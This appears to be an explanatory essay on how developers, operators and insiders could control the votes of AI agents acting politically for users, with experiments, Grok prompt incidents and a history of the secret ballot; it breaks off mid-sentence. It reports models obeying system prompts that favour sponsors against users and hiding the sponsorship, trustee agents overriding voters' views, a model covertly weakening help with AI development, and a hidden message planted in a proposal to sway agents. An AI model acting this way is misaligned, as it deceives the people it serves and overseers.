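# Preventing developers and other principals from controlling the votes of AI agents that act politically for their users

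## Who controls an AI agent that acts politically for someone

An AI agent is a program that carries out instructions given in ordinary language over several steps, for example by searching the web, filling in a form and sending it. Nearly all agents run on a large language model, a system that a company has trained on very large amounts of text. Some people now ask agents which candidates fit their views or have them write to officials, and in companies and online organisations a few already let agents cast votes for them. These users have rarely built the agent and seldom see all of its instructions. The people who built it or wrote those instructions could make it act politically for purposes other than the user's, and could do this to a great many users at once. The secret ballot and laws against vote-buying are the main protections against controlled votes, but they were designed to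 stop people from bribing or threatening voters. It is much less clear how well they work against people who build or instruct the agents that voters rely on.

### The parties

Suppose Ruth, a voter in California, has a long ballot and an AI assistant to help with it. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall describes the state's November 2024 ballot, which had ten statewide propositions, followed by races for legislators, judges, school boards and water districts, and came with an official guide of 128 pages. In 2026, 61 people ran for governor. The New Republic, drawing on a *New York Times* report, described one Californian who uploaded that ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, used it to narrow the governor's race to two Democrats, and finished the ballot in half an hour. Ruth similarly tells her assistant what she cares about and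 goes through the big races with it, then asks it to pick for her in the races for judge, which she knows nothing about.

Ruth is the represented person, the user for whom the agent votes, signs or comments. The developer is the company that trained the model behind the agent. The operator is the company or body that offers the agent to users and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before Ruth types anything and that she usually doesn't see. One company may be both developer and operator. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and runs the Claude.ai website. If Ruth had used a ballot helper that her trade union had built on Claude, the union would be the operator and Anthropic would still be the developer.

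All three are principals, meaning people or bodies whose instructions or design choices the agent follows. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the person on whose behalf an agent acts, so only Ruth would count in their sense. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that work inside people's online accounts, takes a similar view to the lawyers'. It says that such an agent gains no right of its own to enter a platform and that its authority derives from the user's. That seems correct about authority, but most of the assistant's behaviour when it handles a judge's name on Ruth's ballot comes from training and instructions that other people supplied.

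Ruth's employer, a campaign and a government are all outsiders with no place in the agent's chain of instructions, so they must work through someone who has one or put material where the agent will read it. The New Republic noted that consultants already sell campaigns help in getting chatbots to give friendlier answers about a candidate. A government can also press the developer. On 1 July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. The proposal would in principle protect Ruth, but the magazine objected that the administration of the day would decide what counts as ideological and so gain influence over the answers itself.

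The problem is control of Ruth's agent by anyone else, which is narrower than influence over it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewards Claude during training for treating opposing political views with equal depth, then repeats the instruction in the system prompts for every conversation on Claude.ai. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, undertook in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to monitor its models for bias and keep their answers politically neutral. Ruth would presumably approve of both. Steering means moving an agent's political actions away from what the person it represents would choose, and an instruction to be even-handed need not do that. But a company could give a slanted instruction through the same training and system prompts, and Ruth would have trouble telling the two apart. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT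 to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, who studies the behavioural effects of AI, pointed out that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose which sources to draw on, so it is hard to know what biases shape the answers.

### The ladder of delegation

How much a controller can do depends on how much Ruth has delegated to the agent. At the lowest level, the agent advises and she decides. At the next, it drafts something like a letter to a council member, which she reads and sends. Above that, it signs petitions or files comments in her name, and at the highest level it casts her vote. At each higher level, she has fewer chances to notice the controller's influence.

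Asking AI for political advice is already common. Hall and two colleagues estimated that about one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for it, according to the Free Systems essay. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, as he spent hours working through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, except for candidates in the Make America Great Again movement, and went through the Senate race with it issue by issue. Early on, ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote. Some users want to be told. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for.

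Help with drafting is just as easy to get, within limits that the developer sets. OpenAI forbids using its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use them for everyday writing and translation. Government agencies already receive AI-written comments on proposed rules. Petitions are less open to agents, at least in some places. The Arizona Legislature's *16-102. Power of attorney; prohibited use* bars the use of a power of attorney or any other proxy to sign one.

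Unlike other kinds of votes, public elections legally require a human voter. *N.Y. Election Law Section 8-312*, as published by Public.Law, requires voters to "retire alone" to a booth and mark the ballot there, with an exception for people entitled to assistance. The Arizona statute bars the use of proxies to vote another person's ballot, as it does for petitions. Britain allows some proxy voting. Erskine May's *Postal and proxy voting*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary practice, explains that electors vote in person unless the absent voters list shows a right to vote by post or by proxy. But a proxy at a parliamentary election must be a person who is or will be on the electoral register, which excludes software. An agent could not vote in its own right either. Wyoming, for instance, reserves the vote for US citizens aged 18 or over, as the OSET Institute's *AI Serving Elected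 Office* noted when discussing VIC, an AI candidate for mayor there.

A state might still try to change this. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, the law professor Frazier imagines a state that builds each citizen a digital clone from tax returns, social media and streaming accounts and lets the clone fill in the ballot. A losing candidate sues. The state replies that the Constitution lets it decide the manner of elections, that no federal law bans AI agents from them, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. The clone's developers add that the clone is legally the voter, so nobody has delegated anything. Frazier reads the Constitution as forbidding the state to count any vote that a human did not explicitly cast. This is one scholar's interpretation, and the question is untested, though existing statutes lean the same way.

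All these rules apply when a voter marks the ballot. They do not stop Ruth from copying her assistant's picks onto the paper, and a voter who copies without thinking has delegated the vote in practice, though not legally. Whoever controls an assistant's advice can therefore control votes even where the law bars machines from voting.

Software has gone further in shareholder voting and in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by the votes of people who hold their digital tokens. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) observes that mutual fund managers vote on behalf of investors whose preferences they know little about. Agents that do know those preferences would have an obvious use here. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system called Proxy IQ. Some DAOs, including Arbitrum, also have AI delegates, which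 are agents with authority to cast votes for a person or group.

### Delegates, trustees and the silent user

If Ruth's assistant did cast her vote, it might come to a measure on a subject she had never mentioned. Political theory has two old accounts of what a representative should do. A delegate acts as the constituents would, while a trustee acts on his or her own judgement of what is best for them. An "AI delegate" may behave as either, despite the name. Edmund Burke defended trustees to the electors of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". James Madison, who described representative government in the *Federalist Papers* as delegation to a few citizens elected by the rest, also warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm", which remains a reason to be cautious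 about trustees.

If Ruth has stated a view, a delegate follows it, while a trustee may overrule it. If she hasn't, a delegate has to predict her vote from whatever else it knows, while a trustee has to work out what would be good for her. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured how the trustee's task changes the votes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write profiles of a hundred imaginary Americans, then had four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, vote on policies on each one's behalf. The policies included contested ones, such as a higher minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as childhood vaccination.

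In the delegate condition the model predicted how the person would vote. In one version of the trustee condition it gave a score from 0 to 100 for how well the person would fare after a "yes", and another for a "no", in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the six scores for each option:

$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}u_{t}$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent voted for whichever option had the higher total. A second version used one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without a voter to represent, and called this its default. On contested policies, the defaults tended to be liberal.

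Trusteeship moved the votes toward those defaults. Claude Sonnet's votes on contested policies matched its default for 57% of the profiles when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee with a long view. For GPT-4o, the match rose from 63% to 83%. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Most of the movement came from particular groups. Under trusteeship, agreement with the default rose from 19% to almost 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. One point in favor of trusteeship is that votes generally moved toward the expert view on issues where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

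A model generated the voters in this experiment, so nobody can check whether the delegate votes were faithful, and the models used are now old. The direction of the result is still what one would expect, because an agent that works out what is good for someone needs some idea of what is good, and that idea comes largely from its training. The shift could therefore happen without anyone at either company intending it.

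A controller can most easily slant the agent's votes on issues Ruth has said nothing about. If she has told the agent to oppose a bond measure and it votes in favour, she can catch the discrepancy. But if she has never mentioned bonds, she has no instruction to check the vote against, and a slanted vote looks like an honest guess. The agent could instead leave the item blank or ask her. The developer or operator chooses which of these it does, and Fulay and colleagues ask that, at the least, any shift toward trusteeship be explicit to users. Burke's electors could see what he did in Parliament, and by 1780 he had so little support in Bristol that he gave up the contest there. Ruth can similarly withdraw her support from the agent only if she looks at its votes.

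### The case for AI proxies

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, give serious reasons to want such agents anyway in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). They argue that representatives exist because not everyone can be in the room for every decision, and that voters can send them only coarse signals, by choosing a candidate every few years and occasionally voting yes or no on a ballot measure. A popular idea can fail because of its wording, and it may be years before voters get another chance to approve it. A proxy that knew a voter's views could handle hundreds of items, and questions with more than two answers. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote as a legislature. If everyone had equal access, people who now vote least might gain the most. When a proxy could not confidently infer its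 owner's position, it would ask, as often as the owner liked, and the owner would learn how far to trust it by checking its guesses.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on every piece of legislation according to that citizen's preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) is more cautious. It treats "digital twins", which are models of a single person's political preferences, as assistants or intermediaries that could express those preferences in more detail than a choice among parties does.

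In the AI Frontiers essay, Schneier and Sanders warn that a proxy will not work if it leans toward someone else's views, "such as the views of the corporation that built it", or if voters have to worry about hacking. They also fear that people who leave the arguing to proxies will stop forming convictions and start believing the AI's version of their preferences. That would make control harder to define, because steering moves a vote away from what the person would choose, and someone who has absorbed the agent's account of her opinions may no longer see anything to object to. As a remedy, Schneier and Sanders argue in *How to build AI for democracy* that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies, and that people should be able to learn what biases it brings into democratic processes.

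Lavi identifies the same difficulty in setting up the model. Somebody with central power would have to create a system meant to take power away from the centre, and people who have gained power tend to keep it. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry about the model and answers it only with a wager that a system nobody develops will certainly never come into use. An AI in public office raises the same question of who runs it. Albania made the AI system Diella a cabinet minister in 2025. Prosecutors there accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

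### One change, many votes

Human helpers are biased too. Ruth's brother-in-law may slant his advice, but other voters get advice from other people, and over a whole electorate many of the slants cancel out. Agents that share a model lack that independence. An operator that rewrites its system prompt changes the agent for all of its users, and a developer that retrains the model can change it for the users of every operator who adopts the new version. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move toward trustee-like agents could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models. Delegation can concentrate power further. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that under liquid democracy, in which people may pass their votes to someone who may pass them on again, a single capable agent could collect the votes of many users.

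Suppose that in an election with a million voters, a fifth follow agents that run on one model, and a change to that model flips one in twenty of those votes from one candidate to the other. Those 10,000 flipped votes move the margin by 20,000, because each is lost by one candidate and gained by the other. That is two percentage points, enough to decide a close race. Someone who wanted to buy the same result would have to approach 10,000 people, any of whom might go to the police, while the developer can change the model without approaching anyone, and the voters may have nothing to report. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, warns that agents that misrepresent people could distort a collective decision while participation still appeared broad, and that the people affected might never see it.

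## How a developer could change the votes of many agents at once

The developer or the operator can take control of Ruth's vote at any stage from training the model to casting the vote. The developer trains the model. The operator writes the system prompt and usually decides how the agent asks about her views, where it looks for information and what it does when she has given no instruction. Either company can also replace the agent with a new version after she has authorised the old one.

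### Training

Developers train a model on a large amount of text, then train it again on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), which tests how models vote on real proposals, cites earlier studies in which this second round moved models to the left from near the centre.

Barmettler gave nine leading models the official booklets that explain federal proposals to Swiss voters, covering 48 referendums from March 2021 to March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main test, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison. Of the other eight, xAI's Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%), and Mistral's model voted No on 40 (83%). Neither favoured one side of politics. Grok, for example, voted No on 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive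 position and on 94% of those where Yes was the conservative one. A No keeps the law as it is, so voters who relied on such a model without giving it firm instructions would become a bloc against change, though there is no sign that either company wanted that.

The language of the booklet also affected the models' answers. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time, so two voters with the same views could get opposite votes because one of them reads French. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent 98% of the time and matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums. The results were public and the model may have seen many of them in training, which makes the 47 matches less impressive.

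A developer could steer votes through training by choosing examples and ratings that favour one side. The slant would then lie in the billions of numbers that make up the model, with no text that an outsider could read and object to. But training is slow and its side effects are hard to predict, so a developer who wanted a quick change would more likely edit the system prompt.

### The system prompt

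Hall's experiment for Free Systems shows how much an agent's votes can depend on this text. Hall wrote a system prompt setting out the principles of ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that tells investors how to vote their shares), and had Claude Sonnet 4 use it to judge 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right wording, the agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of them. Small changes in wording, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed this rate. Hall gives no separate rate for each wording, and 35 proposals is a small sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both phrases sound harmless, and an investor who read either would probably have let it pass. Outsiders can also sway agents through the text of a proposal. Hall did this by hiding a message in a proposal's text where only software could read it.

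*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) found that wording had a much larger effect. Kang drew imaginary voters from Korean census and survey data, 5,000 for each simulated election, and had a language model decide how each would vote. Under a plain prompt, 97% of the politically moderate voters chose the progressive side. When the prompt supplied only demographic details, 82% did. Kang then rewrote the prompt to state which camp each party belonged to, to describe moderates as equally likely to vote for either camp, and to tell the model to reason as the voter and not as an AI. That share fell to 59%.

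Kang changed the prompt to make election forecasts more accurate. Someone with the same access could just as easily make an agent less accurate. Moderates made up about 48% of the simulated electorate, so a 38-point drop among them would move roughly 18% of all votes.

Many models will follow an instruction that works against their user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with flight bookings. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to choose between recommending a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In a test of disclosure, models often failed to mention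 the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%.

A clear request from the user gave only partial protection. When users asked to buy from a particular unsponsored airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of cases. Developers have since released newer models and train specifically for political balance, so these rates may not carry over to votes. But the prompt in this experiment was only a suggestion, and the models differed so much that an operator could have chosen a compliant one.

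The best-documented political use of a system prompt concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI trains and also runs on his social network, X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used on different dates in 2025. According to the passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData (2025) quotes, by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

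A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts seem to have caused most of the slant. They were evidently imprecise, since answers to a third of the questions moved in the opposite direction from the one xAI wanted. Still, Fortune (2025) reported that in the same month Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

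### The interview and the sources

Before an agent can vote for Ruth, it must learn what she thinks. The operator chooses the questions, the possible answers and how the agent condenses her answers into a profile. Many voters would get a different profile if they were asked "Should the state raise taxes to spend more on housing?" instead of "Should the state spend more on housing?", and an agent could follow either profile faithfully. Hall built a personal delegate by working out a statement of political philosophy with Claude, the model that would then apply it. A slant in the model could therefore affect the delegate both when the model helps write the statement and when it applies it.

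An operator could change many votes by altering what goes into users' profiles, for example by leaving one topic out of the interview or recording a lukewarm answer as a firm one. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models 36,300 imaginary voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election and asked which party each voter should support. Stated policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details moved them by at most 7 points.

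Agents also pick up information that nobody meant as an instruction. In the last days before the 2026 US midterms, researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask it the same election questions with its memory of their earlier conversations switched on and off. In the preliminary results of the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect is small, and might even be welcome in a delegate. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which would be hard for a user to notice.

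The sources an agent reads can be selected in the same way. In the Japanese experiment, all five models, from three companies, recommended the Communist Party when given left-leaning positions, although other parties held the same positions. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to which sources are available to the models on the web. The Communist Party lets anyone read its site and newspaper, while Japan's major news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The models often treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

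This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the two versions of Grok in the study relied mainly on national newspapers and still showed some of the strongest pulls toward the Communists. The researchers also isolated the effect of one source by letting the same Grok model search posts on X as well as the web. Each party's share of the model's recommendations changed by less than two percentage points.

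A company could deliberately use this channel by excluding some outlets or ranking others first. According to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*, users found in July 2025 that Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, looked up posts by Musk, xAI's owner, without being asked, before it answered political questions. Developers who reproduced the behaviour suspected that training or hidden instructions caused it, and xAI soon removed it with a new system prompt. If an agent looked up posts by its developer's owner before each vote, those posts would steer its votes even if the rest of the agent were neutral.

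### Silence, refusal and abstention

Ruth will not have a view on everything on the ballot, so her agent needs a rule for the rest. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes a test of what models do when they know nothing about the voter. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate. Both models could search the web. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, but Convovo got these forced answers through the programming interface for developers. An operator building a voting agent would use that interface too, and its choice between the two models could decide the vote of every user who had told the agent nothing about their views.

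The operator can also make the agent act more like a trustee. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, this pulled votes toward the model's own positions for both lower-income and Republican profiles. An operator could do this to every user's agent by making the agents give more weight to the long term, without changing any wording about politics.

Refusals also affect the vote count. GPT refused 313 of Convovo's 1,437 questions, and Grok refused 375. In a later test, Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one caused the refusals. Either way, settings with no obvious political content can make a model abstain when it would otherwise vote.

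In the Japanese study, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than half the time when the voter had stated no position, and much less often when the voter had stated one. These refusals mainly affect people who told the agent little. If these people lean to one side, that side loses votes, and the operator can describe the refusals as caution.

### Changes between authorisation and the vote

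Ruth might try out an agent in September, like its picks and let it vote in November. By then it could be running on another model or under other instructions. In July 2025, for example, xAI changed Grok's instructions four times in ten days. On 6 July it told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed the directive two days later, after Grok had written a run of offensive posts and praised Hitler. On 11 July a new prompt told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

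Grok's answers changed with its prompts. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under its May prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but named the left under the prompt of 6 July.

Some of this was apparently an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* relays xAI's explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July reactivated discarded instructions for 16 hours. The company had to run experiments to find which lines were responsible. In the statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, it named three, one of which merely told Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it. If a developer needs experiments to learn what its own prompt does, a user has little chance of foreseeing the effect of an update, even if she can read the full text.

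Models' answers can also drift without any announced change. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study that put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reported that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over those months. Some of the shift may reflect news from the election campaign rather than anything the developers did. Either way, a delegate authorised at the start of the campaign could have voted differently by the end.

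### Who could give the order

A company's management has the easiest access to all these stages, and it can order a change that users don't see. In a non-political example from June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5, a document published alongside the model, that the model would detect requests aimed at building advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible (quoted in Willison, 2026). People knew about the limit because Anthropic had disclosed it, but a company that wanted to weaken its agents' work for one party's voters would presumably leave that out of the system card.

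An owner can bypass a company's managers to change how its model answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when a user asked Grok in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his. Musk made this promise in public, but an owner could request a similar change in a private message.

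A single employee may be able to change how many agents vote. In February 2025, somebody at xAI edited Grok's prompt to tell it to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk had played no part. Users noticed the edit because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company reversed it.

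On 14 May another change made Grok talk about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI again called the change unauthorised and said someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI then published its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub (The Decoder, 2025). These accounts come from xAI, which had a reason to blame individuals. If they are true, a major chatbot's political behaviour was changed twice within three months, on each occasion by one person, and the company's checks did not stop the second change.

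An intruder who stole such an employee's login could presumably have done the same. A subtler edit might have lasted longer, since users complained about both of these within days.

Governments can pressure developers, as with the Federal Trade Commission's proposal and a White House statement, quoted by Miyazaki and Hall, that calls on developers to build systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A developer that depends on government contracts or permits might decide it is safer to change answers that officials dislike.

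### How far the margin moves

Let $d$ be the share of all votes that people delegate to agents, $s$ one provider's share of those delegated votes, and $f$ the fraction of that provider's votes that flip from one side to the other. In a contest with two options, each flipped vote counts twice, so the margin moves by

$$\Delta = 2\,d\,s\,f$$

Suppose people delegate a fifth of all votes, one provider handles 40% of these, and a change flips 5% of the votes that provider handles. The provider then casts 8% of all votes, and the change flips 0.4% of all votes, which moves the margin by 0.8 percentage points. The closest of the 48 Swiss referendums ended at 50.4% to 49.6%, a margin of about 0.8 points, so a change of this size could have turned it into a tie.

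Nobody knows what $d$ would be in a public election, even if it includes voters who copy an agent's picks. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys that put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question, and not all of these adults will follow the AI's suggestions. A fifth is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate. In company votes, where fund managers already vote for millions of investors, a fifth could be too low.

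An agent that abstains instead of switching sides moves the margin by half as much, because one side loses a vote and the other gains nothing. If several providers have slanted agents, their effects add up when they favor the same side and partly cancel when they favor opposite sides. For example, if a second provider with 20% of the delegated votes flips 5% of those votes in the opposite direction, the shift falls from 0.8 points to 0.4.

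Counting on this would be unwise. Although GPT and Grok leaned in opposite directions in Convovo's test, Barmettler found that the leading models agreed with one another more than politicians of the same party do when answering the Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates.

Mistakes by agents need not matter much if they are independent. Take a million delegated votes, split evenly, and suppose that each agent has a 5% chance of casting the wrong vote, whatever the others do. About 25,000 votes go astray on each side, and these errors nearly cancel. The margin still moves a little by chance, with a standard deviation of

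$$2\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 440$$

votes. Now suppose instead that a developer flips 5% of the votes on one side only and the agents get everything else right. That is 25,000 flipped votes out of 500,000, and the margin moves by 50,000, more than a hundred times as far. (In the formula, $f$ is 0.025 here, because the flipped votes are 2.5% of the total.)

| A million delegated votes, evenly split | Wrong votes | Typical movement of the margin |
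|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% errors on both sides | about 50,000 | about 440 |
| Errors of 5.5% on one side and 4.5% on the other | about 50,000 | about 10,000 |
| 5% of one side flipped, no other errors | 25,000 | 50,000 |

The steered agents make half as many mistakes as the careless ones, so they would score better on a test that counted only correct votes. The middle row is perhaps the most realistic case for a model that nobody has tampered with. There, a difference of one percentage point between the two sides' error rates moves the margin by 10,000 votes, even though the average error rate stays at 5%.

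### Deliberate steering and unintended bias

Most of the slants in these studies were probably unintended. Kang did not set out to make moderates progressive, and Mistral is unlikely to have wanted a model that opposes reform. But a vote that a model flips because of its training data changes the margin as much as one it flips on somebody's orders. Almost all of Kang's moderates went to the same side, so their errors did not cancel out as independent errors might have.

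Whether a bias is deliberate matters more over a series of votes than in a single vote. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write about 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election of 2026 and collected 148,302 responses. No model had a clear preference for a party, and their leanings varied with the issue and the task. A bias like that might help one side on a migration measure and the other on a climate measure, so some of its effects would cancel over a long ballot. Someone steering the agents on purpose could push every contest the same way, or act only in the close ones and undo the change after the count. An accidental bias normally remains after the vote, so researchers can still find it.

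The distinction between deliberate and unintended bias can be unclear. Suppose a developer's own tests show, a month before an election, that its agents lose more of one side's votes than the other's. If the managers leave the model as it is because they like the likely result, it is hard to call the bias unintended, even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

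## How open voting let landlords and employers control votes, and how the secret ballot stopped them

Landlords and employers once controlled large numbers of votes. In 1841 the British politician Lord Stanley observed that people forecast county elections by counting the great landowners and considering how many tenants each had. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) quotes him, along with a historian's estimate that by 1807 patronage had settled the result in 300 parliamentary seats in advance. The tenants cast these votes themselves, but many could not risk offending the owner of their farm. The economist David Ricardo wrote of such a voter in 1824: "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord".

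### Demand, observation and reward

A landlord, employer or party agent who wants to control a vote tells the voter whom to support, finds out how he voted, and then rewards or punishes him. The instructions, rewards and punishments achieve little if the vote stays secret. The American legal scholar John Wigmore, quoted in Heckelman's *The secret ballot protects the incumbency advantage*, wrote in 1889 that nobody bought a vote without proof that "the goods were delivered". A voter who took the money might have taken three times as much from the other side.

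A simple inequality shows how much depends on observation. Let $L$ be what the voter loses if the patron punishes him, and $v$ what it is worth to him to vote as he likes. Let $q_d$ be the chance of punishment if he disobeys and $q_o$ the chance if he obeys. He has a reason to obey when

$$(q_d-q_o)\,L>v$$

Suppose eviction would cost a tenant £40 and he would give up £2 to vote freely. If the landlord sees every vote and evicts everyone who disobeys and no one else, $q_d$ is 1 and $q_o$ is 0, so the tenant obeys. If the landlord can only guess, he is as likely to evict the tenant after a loyal vote as after a disloyal one. The left side is then zero, and the threat gives the tenant no reason to obey, even if eviction would ruin him. The same holds for a bribe, with $L$ as the money the patron withholds. Voters act on the chances they believe in, so a patron who cannot see the vote keeps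 some power over anyone who thinks the patron can see it.

### Four ways of seeing a vote

In Britain before 1872, voters announced their choice aloud. *An Introduction to Special Issue* (Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq, 2016) describes polling in front of the town hall, or in a church or marketplace, with party watchers present. A clerk wrote down each voter's name, occupation and address next to his choice. A landlord could look up how his tenants had voted in these poll books afterwards, so he didn't have to attend.

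Germany used paper ballots to elect its national parliament, the Reichstag, from 1871, and the vote was officially secret. But the parties often printed the ballots, and a poor man in the countryside might be able to get only the squire's. Voters handed their ballots to the chairman of the polling station, who put them in the urn and could easily learn how each person had voted. Bismarck supported wider voting rights in 1871 because he expected landlords' control of rural votes to offset the growing number of urban workers.

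Isabela Mares's *From Open Secrets to Secret Voting* (2015) examines how German employers used these weaknesses. Mares coded reports on 15% of the contested elections of the period, noting whether employers had intimidated voters, how, and at what stage of the election. Some employers handed workers the ballots they were to cast. Mares argues that where economic conditions let employers punish workers at little expense, workers had good reason to believe the threats and were less willing to risk their livelihoods by casting a different ballot.

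In the United States, parties printed tickets that differed in size and colour. A party's agent could follow a voter to the ballot box, check that he used the right ticket and pay him as he came out. The usual ticket was a strip that listed one party's candidates, and according to *Ballot reform the personal vote and political representation*, the vast majority of voters used it to vote for the same party for every office. An agent who saw the ticket's colour therefore usually knew how someone had voted in all the races. Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, cite an 1892 estimate that 16% of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at two to twenty dollars each.

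American employers also watched how their workers voted. Bangor Daily News (2018) quotes a report that one owner in Maine's granite industry in the 1870s "discharged everyone who did not vote the Republican ticket". A resident of Rockland complained that employers stood at the polls and had illegal coloured ballots made to identify those who voted against them.

It is hard to say how common such abuses were. The University of Virginia's *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* treats the highest estimates of fraud, which reach perhaps 40% of the vote, as allegations. Much of the evidence comes from petitions against election results, usually filed by losing parties, who had good reason to exaggerate.

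Chile kept using ballots printed by the parties until 1958, so anyone voting Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. The voters most dependent on landlords were the *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on large estates, often where their families had lived for generations. They were free to leave, but most would have been worse off as migrant labourers or in the nitrate fields of the north. Landlords questioned visitors to the workers' homes and could expel them from the property.

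Baland and Robinson argue that treating workers well gave landlords power over their votes. A landlord cannot watch a worker all day, so he may offer more than the worker could earn elsewhere, to make him afraid of losing the job. Economists call this surplus a rent. The landlord can then make voting as instructed another condition of keeping the job, at little or no extra cost.

In their model, a right-wing party competes for the votes of left-wing farm workers and independent farmers. If $b$ is the most that the left-wing party would pay for a vote, and $v$ is again the value of voting freely, the right-wing party must pay

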